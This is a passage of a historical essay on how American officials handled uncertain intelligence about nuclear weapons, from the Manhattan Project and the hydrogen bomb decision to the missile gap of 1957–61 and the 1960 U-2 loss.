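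The fear of a German bomb was a false alarm. The German army gave up on a quick bomb in 1942, and German physicists continued with small reactor experiments. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a "false fear" had spurred President Roosevelt's decision to build the bomb. But the decision was not an overreaction, because nobody in Washington or London could have ruled out a German bomb in 1941, and a German monopoly would have been far worse for the Allies than an unnecessary project. If the harm from a German monopoly would have been fifty times the project's cost, and the project would have prevented that harm, building the bomb was worthwhile if the probability of a German monopoly was above 2%.

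The Allies learned the truth about two years late. An American intelligence unit, the Alsos mission, followed the advancing armies through Europe to find German laboratories, papers and scientists. In late November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left behind. They showed that the Germans had not yet achieved a chain reaction in a reactor, let alone built the factories a bomb would need. This convinced Goudsmit, but some officials wanted more evidence because one set of papers could be incomplete or planted. The mission kept looking until it found the unfinished reactor and most of the leading scientists in spring 1945.

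The news did not stop the project. In September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. The United States had also paid for most of the factories by then, so finishing the bomb would cost much less than starting it had. These were arguable reasons to continue, but they were not why the project began. Alsos was an accurate test, but it had almost no value of information for the decision to continue, because officials would have made the same choice whatever it found.

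One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, did treat the news as a reason to stop. He had joined the project in 1944 because he thought an Allied bomb might deter Hitler from using a German one. He came to doubt that Germany could succeed, but he kept working because, as the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him, he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". He resigned when he learned, in late 1944, that Germany had abandoned its project long before. An interview summary in the online archive Digital Commonwealth says instead that he left because the Allied bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended, which would also have removed his reason for working on it.

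Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, according to Holdren's *Science* obituary, *Retrospective*. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) recounts that officials accused him of being a spy and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He therefore could not discuss with them the evidence he had acted on. Rotblat later recalled that most of those who stayed gave scientific curiosity as their reason, while some hoped to shorten the war with Japan and others feared for their careers.

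Roosevelt had made the bomb a top priority without saying what evidence would end that priority, and nobody had the job of raising the question when the evidence arrived. A stopping rule set in 1942 could have required the president to decide again whether to continue once the German threat had gone, based on the merits of using the bomb against Japan, without automatically cancelling the project.

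### The Soviet test of August 1949

In July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman that it was "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that the "most probable date" was mid-1953. Burr (2009) published this and other declassified estimates for the National Security Archive. Several agencies jointly reached the same conclusion in July 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the most probable date and about ten months before the date considered remotely possible.

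In October 1949, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months", which is true if one counts from mid-1950, the earliest date in its estimate. Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, read out the estimate's most likely date, mid-1953. McMahon's measure is fairer because governments plan around the most likely date. But even the smaller error was serious, because the true date fell outside the analysts' whole range.

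The analysts were surprised partly because they failed to consider evidence that CIA agents had already obtained. The agents had details of production in the Soviet zone of Germany of very pure calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. The analysts also did not know how thoroughly Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. According to Burr, that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

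Officials learned of the test quickly because a few had prepared for it. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted a detection system to prevent an "atomic Pearl Harbor". The army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the air force the job in 1947. An interim network was running by the spring of 1949, although intelligence analysts did not expect a test soon.

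On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. This was the monitoring network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. On that record alone, the chance that the new alert came from a bomb was about 1%. To raise it to 99%, investigators needed evidence about 11,000 times more likely to appear after an explosion than without one. Chemical analysis could provide that by finding fresh fission products, which a bomb leaves but an earthquake doesn't.

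To check the evidence, the air force sent up more planes, the British sampled the air north of Scotland, and the navy tested rainwater in Alaska and Washington. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory and a private company, Tracerlab, analysed the debris separately. On 9 September Hillenkoetter could tell Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination". By 19 September air force scientists had concluded that the debris came from a plutonium bomb exploded in the last days of August. The next day, CIA analysts who had little contact with this work issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

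Truman announced the test on 23 September, 20 days after the flight. Waiting for confirmation did very little harm, because the test had already happened and the United States had no urgent measure that a three-week delay would have ruined.

After underestimating the Soviet Union, the air force began to overestimate it. In early October it reported that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. But Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. American analysts later overestimated Soviet missiles too.

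### The case against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test was evidence about fission bombs, but the most important decision it prompted was about the hydrogen bomb, which neither country had. In a hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, the heat of a fission bomb makes light atoms fuse. American officials called the proposed weapon "the Super". On 5 October Strauss urged the other commissioners to make an effort to develop it, comparable if necessary to the one that had produced the first atomic bombs.

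The commission consulted its scientific advisers, who met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. They unanimously opposed an all-out effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949). In response to the Soviet bomb, they instead called for studies of how to produce more fission material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons.

The committee's technical argument was that nobody knew how to build the Super. The plan was to use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, probably with tritium, a much scarcer form, as an intermediate fuel. Further theory could not settle whether this would work, and no experiment short of a full test would help much. The committee could not give odds for any particular design, but it thought "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years.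 If the weapon worked, only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power, because one could always add more deuterium.

The eight members present disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide and that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they said, America's large stock of atomic bombs would allow a "comparably effective" reprisal. They also hoped American restraint would set an example.

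The minority, physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they linked American restraint to a pledge by other nations not to develop it. They wrote that it was "highly probable" that instruments could detect another country's test even without inspectors.

The majority's policy would therefore be safe only if the United States could tolerate a Soviet monopoly for a time. The minority's policy depended less on Soviet goodwill, because a Soviet test would end the bargain and free the United States to respond. But a country could do everything short of a test without being caught.

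### The case for going ahead

On 9 November David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, sent Truman a memorandum of the commissioners' views (Lilienthal, 1949). Lilienthal and two others opposed developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international controls and to develop it if that failed. The commissioners agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build the weapon in about the time the United States would need, and that the United States needed "vigorous action now" to be reasonably sure of keeping up with a determined Soviet effort.

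The commissioners disagreed about which choice was easier to reverse. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, argued that a president could undo a decision against the bomb more easily than a decision to go full speed ahead, and he wanted an early review. Strauss replied, in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), that if the United States renounced the bomb and then changed its mind at a tense moment, others might see the change as a sign of hostile intent. Smyth was right about the money and the factories. Strauss's point applies to a public renunciation, which the opponents wanted. A quiet decision to wait would have avoided much of the problem, but the commissioners doubted that it could stay secret.

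McMahon argued in a long letter to Truman that the Super's opponents contradicted themselves by calling it uniquely terrible while also saying it would add little to existing bombs. By his figures, one Super might destroy 1,000 square miles, which would otherwise take 143 fission bombs. The opponents could reply that hardly any Soviet targets were that large. McMahon conceded that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, but he listed other possible targets, such as fleets, troops and groups of airfields.

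McMahon also argued that because American and British intelligence had misjudged the date of the first Soviet fission test by three years, it was complacent to assume that the Super was a decade away. The error was a good reason to trust all estimates of Soviet progress less, including reassuring ones. It was weaker evidence that the Soviet Union would be equally quick with the next weapon, because spying had helped with the fission bomb and there was no working American hydrogen bomb to copy.

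The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They called it imperative to find out whether the weapon was feasible, but did not ask for a crash programme.

The forecasts that Truman received differed widely:

| Source, late 1949 | American hydrogen bomb | Soviet hydrogen bomb |
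|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | Better than even chance within five years | Majority: "by no means certain" within ten years |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Better than even chance of success, in three years at least | About as long as the United States would need |
| McMahon | Perhaps early 1952 | Perhaps within two or three years, or less |
| Strauss | Perhaps two years | Possibly well along already |
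| First thermonuclear tests | November 1952 | August 1953, with a more advanced design in November 1955 |

The advisers' estimate of American progress proved fairly accurate, but most of them were much too relaxed about Soviet timing. McMahon and Strauss were closer on the Soviet Union but too optimistic about the United States. The most important unknown was when the Soviet effort had begun. If both countries needed three years and the Soviet Union was only just starting, a six-month American delay risked a Soviet monopoly of about six months. If the Soviet Union had started a year earlier, the same delay risked a monopoly of eighteen months.

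### A seven-minute decision

On 19 November Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. They met only twice, and most of the arguing happened elsewhere. Acheson spoke at length with Conant and Oppenheimer but could not see why Stalin would follow an American example. In January, as newspapers began to report the secret debate, Truman pressed Acheson to finish quickly so that he could decide before public pressure forced him to.

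The three men brought Truman their recommendation on 31 January 1950, and the meeting lasted seven minutes. In Bundy's account, Truman asked "Can the Russians do it?" The others nodded, and he said there was no choice. He did not read the supporting analysis.

Truman's order was more limited than the newspapers suggested. His letter to Lilienthal that day directed the commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and to set the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

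A feasibility study, like a firm's pilot, helps only if a real decision follows it. Acheson expected a successful study to lead straight to production. To satisfy Johnson, he removed a paragraph from the draft that would have explicitly deferred the decision on development. The terms of reference in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the broad policy review that Truman ordered the same day, raise the question of whether the study would prejudge the larger decisions. In early March, before that review was finished, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

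Given what he knew, Truman had good grounds to fund research. The Soviet Union had just beaten the estimates, his advisers thought it could build the weapon, and he could not learn much about feasibility without trying. He had much weaker grounds for deciding everything in January. The deadline came from fear of a public debate, not from new evidence about Soviet progress. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union four days before the decision, but Bundy judges that the confession came too late to influence it.

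The programme began with a design that later proved unworkable. Calculations during 1950 made it look far less promising and showed that it would need much more tritium than expected. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach only in early 1951. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviet Union was bound to build the bomb eventually, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Truman's order probably helped Teller and Ulam's breakthrough come sooner by keeping good physicists on the problem, so the early failures do not show that the research was wasted.

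The physicist Herbert York, who later directed an American weapons laboratory, compared each side's tests and concluded that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still had time to match the Soviet programme. In the meantime, he argued, its far larger stock of fission bombs would have protected it. The yields support his conclusion, since the Soviet device of August 1953 yielded about 400 kilotons, less than the roughly 500 kilotons from a pure fission bomb that the United States had tested the previous November.

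York argues that there was very little chance of the Soviet Union moving out of reach while the United States waited. Strauss disagreed, believing that the United States might not have had time to catch up. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but answers that no president could have avoided severe political damage if the Soviet Union had appeared to break through after the United States decided to hold back. The papers that went to Truman did not separate this real political harm to a president from the risk of military defeat.

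### An offer nobody made

Bundy mainly criticizes Truman for seeing only two choices, to build the hydrogen bomb or to renounce it unilaterally. The United States could also have offered the Soviet Union a ban on thermonuclear tests. Each side would have continued theoretical work, and each could have watched for the other's explosions with the methods that had detected the Soviet test in September. Fermi and Rabi had nearly proposed this, but nobody asked them to develop the idea.

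Bundy's claim that no one presented such a choice to the president is slightly too strong. The commission's memorandum of 9 November mentions that two advisers would make American restraint conditional on a Soviet pledge, and it states that the United States could probably detect the first Soviet test of such a weapon. Truman had both parts of the idea in one document, but nobody had combined them into a proposal he could accept or reject.

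In January 1950, the United States had no hydrogen bomb to test, and it did not conduct its first thermonuclear experiments until the spring of 1951. An offer not to test would therefore have delayed nothing for more than a year, while scientists learned whether a weapon was possible. Unusually, the government could have kept preparing its response while looking for a better outcome.

A ban faced serious objections. McMahon dismissed a Soviet promise without inspection as "a mere paper pledge". He had also heard that distant instruments would not detect the tritium and deuterium from a thermonuclear explosion, and he saw little use in discovering a Soviet test if the United States was by then far behind. A ban might also have slowed American research more than Soviet research, because the commission had to persuade scientists to take part and Stalin did not. Negotiators would also have had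 to agree on a limit, because small amounts of fusion fuel can boost an ordinary fission bomb, a technique Oppenheimer's committee strongly favoured developing.

The doubt about detection was misplaced. The United States detected and announced the Soviet Union's first thermonuclear test in 1953.

### The 1952 proposal to postpone the test

By early 1952 the United States had a promising design and planned a full test for 1 November. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime science, argued privately for seeking an agreement before testing. He belonged to a panel of consultants on disarmament, along with Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles of the CIA. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) records the panel's meeting with officials that May. Bundy, a historian of this episode, also took part in it as the panel's secretary, and he wrote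 to Dulles in July 1952 enclosing the minutes of its June meeting.

Bush explained the reasoning publicly two years later. A test ban could enforce itself because each side would soon know if the other had broken it, but it had to come before the first test. Afterwards, the United States would have a proven weapon and the Soviet Union would not, so a mutual promise to stop testing would preserve an American advantage. Testing was irreversible in this sense, even though the device could be put aside.

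At the time, a short delay seemed likely to do only modest military harm. The experimental device weighed about 80 tons, and no plane could carry it. Officials expected the first weapons to enter the stockpile 18 months after a successful test. Postponing the test by six months would therefore have delayed usable weapons by about six months, or less if engineers had worked on them during the talks.

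Officials who opposed delay feared that they had no such margin. A Defense Department memorandum in the State Department's published records argued that the United States could only assume that the Russians "may be as far along as we are". This assumption reflected a lack of information and was not an estimate of Soviet progress. Planning for the worst is sensible when deciding how much effort to put into a defence, but it makes every delay look equally dangerous, whether a month or five years.

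Bush took the case to Acheson, who would not try to change a plan with so much technical and political support. Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for the sake of a ban. Others suggested waiting until after the presidential election on 4 November, but Truman refused because he thought that would let politics affect national security. The test went ahead on 1 November and destroyed the island where it took place.

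Later evidence suggests that a delay of several months would have been fairly safe. The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 did not use the American principle, which allows a bomb to be almost as powerful as its builders want. The first Soviet test of a bomb that did came in November 1955, more than three years after the American test. Acheson could not have known any of this, but he could have asked how much harm a six-month delay would do under several assumptions about Soviet progress. There is no sign that anyone gave him such an estimate.

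### Whether the Soviet Union would have held back

Most of the evidence suggests that Stalin would not have followed an American example. Soviet records that Russian scientists published in the 1990s show that the government ordered research on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, before its first fission test. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, it ordered scientists to build one. The timing suggests that Truman may have speeded up a programme that had already begun.

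*Research note*, an article in the journal *International Security*, reports that Soviet writers did not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus and that Soviet choices seem to have responded to internal pressures, though it also describes the two countries' weapons decisions as influencing each other. Soviet writers would have found it convenient to blame Truman, so their silence is some evidence that his decision was not a stimulus. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead either way.

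Bundy agrees that Oppenheimer and Conant never gave solid reasons to expect Stalin to follow their example. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* partly defends them by arguing that they knew the Soviet Union might go ahead and thought the United States could safely run that risk. On this reading, they hoped Stalin would follow their example, but their policy did not depend on it.

A negotiated ban is harder to judge because neither side ever proposed one. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, told a Truman Library interviewer that the Soviet Union "would not agree to anything that required their opening up their territory". That is a strong argument against the inspection plans of the 1940s, but it does not apply to a ban that each country could check from outside. In 1963 the two governments agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, with no requirement for inspectors.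 But by then both had hydrogen bombs and could keep testing underground, so they were giving up much less.

Sakharov's account makes a lasting ban in 1950 look unlikely, and Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted one promptly. But an offer can be worth making even if the other side will probably refuse. If a ban would have been worth twenty times what the United States would have given up to seek it, a 5% chance of success was enough to justify the attempt. The United States would have given up less in 1950, when it had nothing to test, than in 1952, when an offer meant postponing a scheduled test.

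## The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and a month later it launched a second, much heavier one. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling dangerously behind, and politicians soon called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap". The alarm was unfounded. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs as early as 1961, but in the middle of that year it had four launchers.

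### From one missile to hundreds

American officials were less surprised than the public. In March 1957, *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957) already described the Soviet missile programme as extensive and very high priority. In early August an American U-2 spy plane photographed the new test range in Kazakhstan. David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, still counts the first ICBM tests and Sputnik among the breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. Within two days of Sputnik's launch, The New York Times was reporting complaints from congressmen about cuts to missile spending (Ryan and Keeley, *Sputnik and US Intelligence*).

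The agencies' first joint ICBM estimate after Sputnik, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), drew on four launches from the new range, two of which had carried satellites. The launches were strong evidence that Soviet engineers could build very powerful rockets, but weaker evidence of a usable weapon because, as the analysts pointed out, a satellite can reach orbit with guidance too inaccurate for a missile. The Joint Staff's intelligence officer did not think flight tests of a specific ICBM had begun. The agencies still expected up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after that, and 500 two or three years after the first 10.

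The figures of 100 and 500 described what Soviet industry could do if its leaders ordered it. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958) repeated them, with a footnote explaining that the agencies had chosen the numbers arbitrarily to measure capacity and were not estimating what the Soviet Union needed or had. The agencies also admitted that they had "no direct evidence" of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. Politicians and generals still treated the numbers as a forecast.

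Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, gives a less innocent explanation for the 500 in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (2013). He traces the number to the "bomber gap", an earlier false alarm. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers at a Moscow air show. Air force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many, and by 1956 the agencies were predicting 500 within four or five years. By American calculations, the Soviet Union would also need roughly 500 to hit its targets in the United States. CIA economists then studied the bombers' tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently building planes in batches of five, not ten as the air force had assumed.

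When the bombers did not appear, Kaplan writes, air force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. The tail numbers had disproved the bomber forecast, but the analysts still believed that the Soviet Union wanted a huge force as soon as possible.

In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, learned that the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so six was far too few for a country forecast to deploy 100 missiles soon. Lanphier concluded that the CIA had missed most of the tests. Over the following months, CIA director Allen Dulles and his staff reluctantly accepted the other explanation, that the forecast was wrong.

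The missile was also a poor weapon because it was huge, its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and each site needed an enormous amount of equipment. American analysts later concluded that the Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. The Soviets hid this by bluffing. In February 1959 their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the country was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

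### The estimates and what analysts later found

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, which record their disagreements in footnotes. The table compares the estimates' projections of Soviet ICBMs with the number of launchers that later analysis found, according to a CIA history in Bird and Bird. The first two estimates counted missiles at completed sites, and the others counted launchers. The mid-1961 figures in the August 1960 row come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

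| Date of estimate | Projected Soviet ICBMs | Launchers later found |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 by mid-1959 to mid-1960; 500 by mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 4 in mid-1960; 38 in mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960; 500 in 1961 or 1962 | 4 in mid-1960; 4 in mid-1961; 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 35 in mid-1960; 140–200 in mid-1961; 350–450 in mid-1963 (air force: 640) | 4; 4; 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961: army and navy 50, CIA 150, air force 200. Mid-1963: 200, 400, 700 | 4; 91 |
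| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961; 150–300 in mid-1963 (air force: 550) | 4; 91 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at the time; 75–125 in mid-1963 (air force: 250) | 4 in mid-1961; 91 |

Estimates of Soviet missile numbers fell in February 1960 partly because the agencies had changed their method. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* estimated what the Soviet Union would probably build instead of what it could build. The slow pace of Soviet testing was a good reason for the change. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts had expected another 20 to 30 tests by the following July, but by August 1959 it had seen only 15 and concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace. Senators suspected a political motive, and Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why Dulles had changed the "yardstick".

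The disagreements followed the interests of the armed services. The air force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave the highest forecasts of the Soviet force, while the army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the army argued that the lack of any sign of deployment was important evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The army was right, though even its forecast for mid-1961 was more than ten times too high.

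Most officials did not take the low figures seriously. They knew the figures suited the army and navy, and they distrusted the navy's intelligence chief because he had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb in 1949. That mistake helped to discredit a forecast that was more accurate than the others.

Many people outside the agencies didn't know that the agencies disagreed. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the air force, checked their conclusions by assuming 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, and thought this was more than reasonable. But the government had stopped sending the joint estimates to contractors after 1958, so the analysts didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

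### How the gap closed

By the summer of 1961 the agencies had much better evidence. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told British and American officers that Khrushchev was bluffing and that his ICBM programme barely existed. Test flights that spring revealed two new missiles, which helped explain why the Soviet Union had deployed so few of the old ones. Corona, a secret American satellite programme, had also photographed large parts of the country, and the pictures showed that many suspected launch sites were not launch sites.

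*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (21 September 1961) cut the estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. US intelligence agencies now had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they had found five confirmed or possible missile complexes.

Partial coverage was enough to rule out a large force. The earlier range for mid-1961 went up to 200 launchers. The agencies' projections assumed eight launchers per complex, so a force that size would have required 25 complexes. If each complex independently had an even chance of being in the covered area, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about 1 in 500.

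The new evidence was not all reassuring, because it confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. The air force still dissented, and put current Soviet ICBM strength at about 50.

### What the government did at once

Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had set up a committee to study civil defence. The Gaither Report, which the committee gave him in November 1957, warned that a surprise attack could soon destroy American bombers on the ground. It proposed spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters, and raising the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Eisenhower rejected the shelter programme but accepted faster work on missiles. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the government started or accelerated at the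 same time.

In 1958 the government also created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) for military research and NASA for civilian space work. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

| Measure | Could the government reverse it? | Was it useful without a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Education spending | Yes, Congress first authorised it for four years | Yes |
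| ARPA and NASA | In law, though agencies are hard to close | Yes |
| Keeping some bombers in the air | Yes, at short notice | Partly, because bombers could also attack the bases |
| Fallout shelters (proposed) | No, most of the cost would have gone into construction | Partly, for the same reason |
| Missiles on submarines | It could retire them but not recover the cost | Yes, up to the number needed to retaliate |
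| Several hundred extra ICBMs | It could retire them but not recover the cost | Much less |
| U-2 and Corona | It could stop the flights, but not undo the loss of a plane | Yes |

Sputnik was reasonable evidence that Soviet science and engineering were stronger than Americans had thought, and spending on education and research made sense on that evidence alone. The case for hundreds of extra missiles depended much more on how many the Soviet Union was deploying, which the United States did not know.

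### Paying to find out

Reconnaissance cost far less than the Gaither committee's proposals would have. The CIA's contract for the first 20 U-2 spy planes was worth about $22 million, excluding engines and the cost of flying them. The committee's proposals would have cost about 2,000 times as much as that contract.

The U-2 could not settle the question. It took excellent photographs of the test ranges but never covered most of the places where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because the Soviet Union had protested and he hoped for an arms agreement.

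Eisenhower approved the Corona spy satellite program in February 1958. It first returned film in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt, and that one mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The decisive estimate of Soviet missile strength came 13 months later, about three and a half years after he approved the program.

In 1967 President Johnson, who as a senator had questioned Dulles in 1960, said that satellite photography alone had been worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme. He said it had shown that the United States was building things it did not need. If so, the country could have gained more by acting on the photographs sooner.

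### Eisenhower's restraint and Kennedy's build-up

Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap. He also had reason to think that a mistake would be survivable. According to the February 1960 estimate, even a Soviet crash programme producing 400 to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 would have left the United States able to retaliate with airborne bombers, aircraft carriers, submarines and some of its own missiles. The air force disputed the estimate's conclusion that such a force would not give the Soviet Union decisive superiority. Eisenhower could not defend himself fully in public because the U-2 was secret.

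John F. Kennedy made the missile gap one of the main issues of his 1960 campaign, as his aide Carl Kaysen recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but the White House disowned the remark. In March Kennedy raised the planned number of submarines carrying Polaris missiles from 19 to 29, and after the September estimate the plan grew to 41. He therefore added 12 of the 22 extra submarines after the gap had disappeared, and those 12 carried 192 missiles. The planned number of Minuteman missiles, the main land-based type, grew from about 600 in the spring of 1961 to a final force of 1,000.

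McNamara recommended further purchases on 23 September, two days after the new estimate, in *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961). He may have had little chance to take the estimate into account. But the decision was still open on 13 November, when General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, described the dispute in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*. The armed services thought the programme was too small, while some of Kennedy's staff thought it was too big. Gresham, a military writer, reports that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, wanted about 10,000 missiles.

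Kennedy had one good reason to keep building. The September estimate covered only the period to mid-1963, and the analysts thought the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year after that. At the higher rate, it could have gone from 125 launchers in mid-1963 to about 725 by mid-1967. But the analysts said such an expansion would require a major construction programme within the next year, which they expected to detect. Kennedy could therefore have waited for signs of construction before ordering more missiles.

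American missiles also took years to build, which was an obvious argument against waiting. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, suggested a way around this in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*. He asked for money for the parts of additional missiles that took longest to make, to "protect the option" of a larger force. LeMay wanted this in addition to the missiles already planned, but Kennedy could have used the same method to postpone part of the order.

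McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large a force with better information about Soviet plans. This fairly explains the orders placed before September 1961. The later orders look more like an overreaction, because by then officials had good evidence that the Soviet force was small and could reasonably expect to notice if it grew.

### Whether the build-up provoked or deterred the Soviet Union

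Critics of the American build-up argue that it pushed the Soviet Union into building the force that Americans had feared. The Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963. By October 1972 it had about 1,527, according to a declassified American assessment on The Black Vault, an online archive. Soviet leaders had reason to feel threatened. The American Prospect's *Did the U.S. Military Plan a Nuclear First Strike for 1963* (1994) describes a July 1961 briefing to Kennedy, when some air force and CIA leaders apparently expected the United States to have enough missile superiority in late 1963 for a successful first strike. A month earlier, the air force had forecast that the Soviet Union would have 550 ICBMs in mid-1963.

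In October 1961 the administration announced that the United States was far ahead, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. A year later he tried to make up some of the difference by putting medium-range missiles in Cuba.

But the Soviet build-up had deeper causes. Work on the second generation of Soviet ICBMs probably became urgent in about 1958, well before Kennedy took office, and in 1961 Penkovsky warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. A wish to match the United States also doesn't explain why the Soviet Union kept building after it passed the American total of 1,054 ICBMs. American decisions probably made the Soviet programme larger or faster, but a smaller American force would not have prevented it.

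Defenders of the build-up argue that American strength deterred a Soviet attack. CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) similarly concluded that, given current and planned American forces, Soviet leaders would not expect to be able to start a general war rationally. This is a good argument for having missiles that could survive an attack and strike back, but a weaker one for the last few hundred missiles, since a few hundred protected ones could already have destroyed the main Soviet cities. The American force clearly did not deter the Soviet Union from building more missiles. Analysts had earlier guessed far too high, but the 1964 estimate of only "some hundreds" of Soviet ICBM launchers by the end of the decade was too low.

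### The U-2 that did not return

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. His targets included suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yurya. According to the CIA history in Bird and Bird, photographs from the flight would have shown launch facilities at both sites and could have revealed the second-generation missile, which would have cast doubt on the high estimates more than a year before they collapsed.

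Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev and the leaders of Britain and France in Paris two weeks later. Eisenhower's government first claimed that the plane had been studying the weather, and Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped but refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed before any real negotiation over Berlin or a nuclear test ban. The leaders might have failed to agree on these anyway. Khrushchev also withdrew his invitation to Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union.

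Eisenhower had told advisers in February that his reputation for honesty was his greatest asset at a summit, and that losing a plane during serious talks could ruin it. He approved the flight anyway. Its photographs would have been almost as useful a month later, when a loss could no longer have wrecked the summit.

Waiting until August would have made the flight largely unnecessary, because Corona returned its first film that month. But Eisenhower could not have counted on that in April, when every Corona mission so far had failed.

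## Suspected weapons in Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2007

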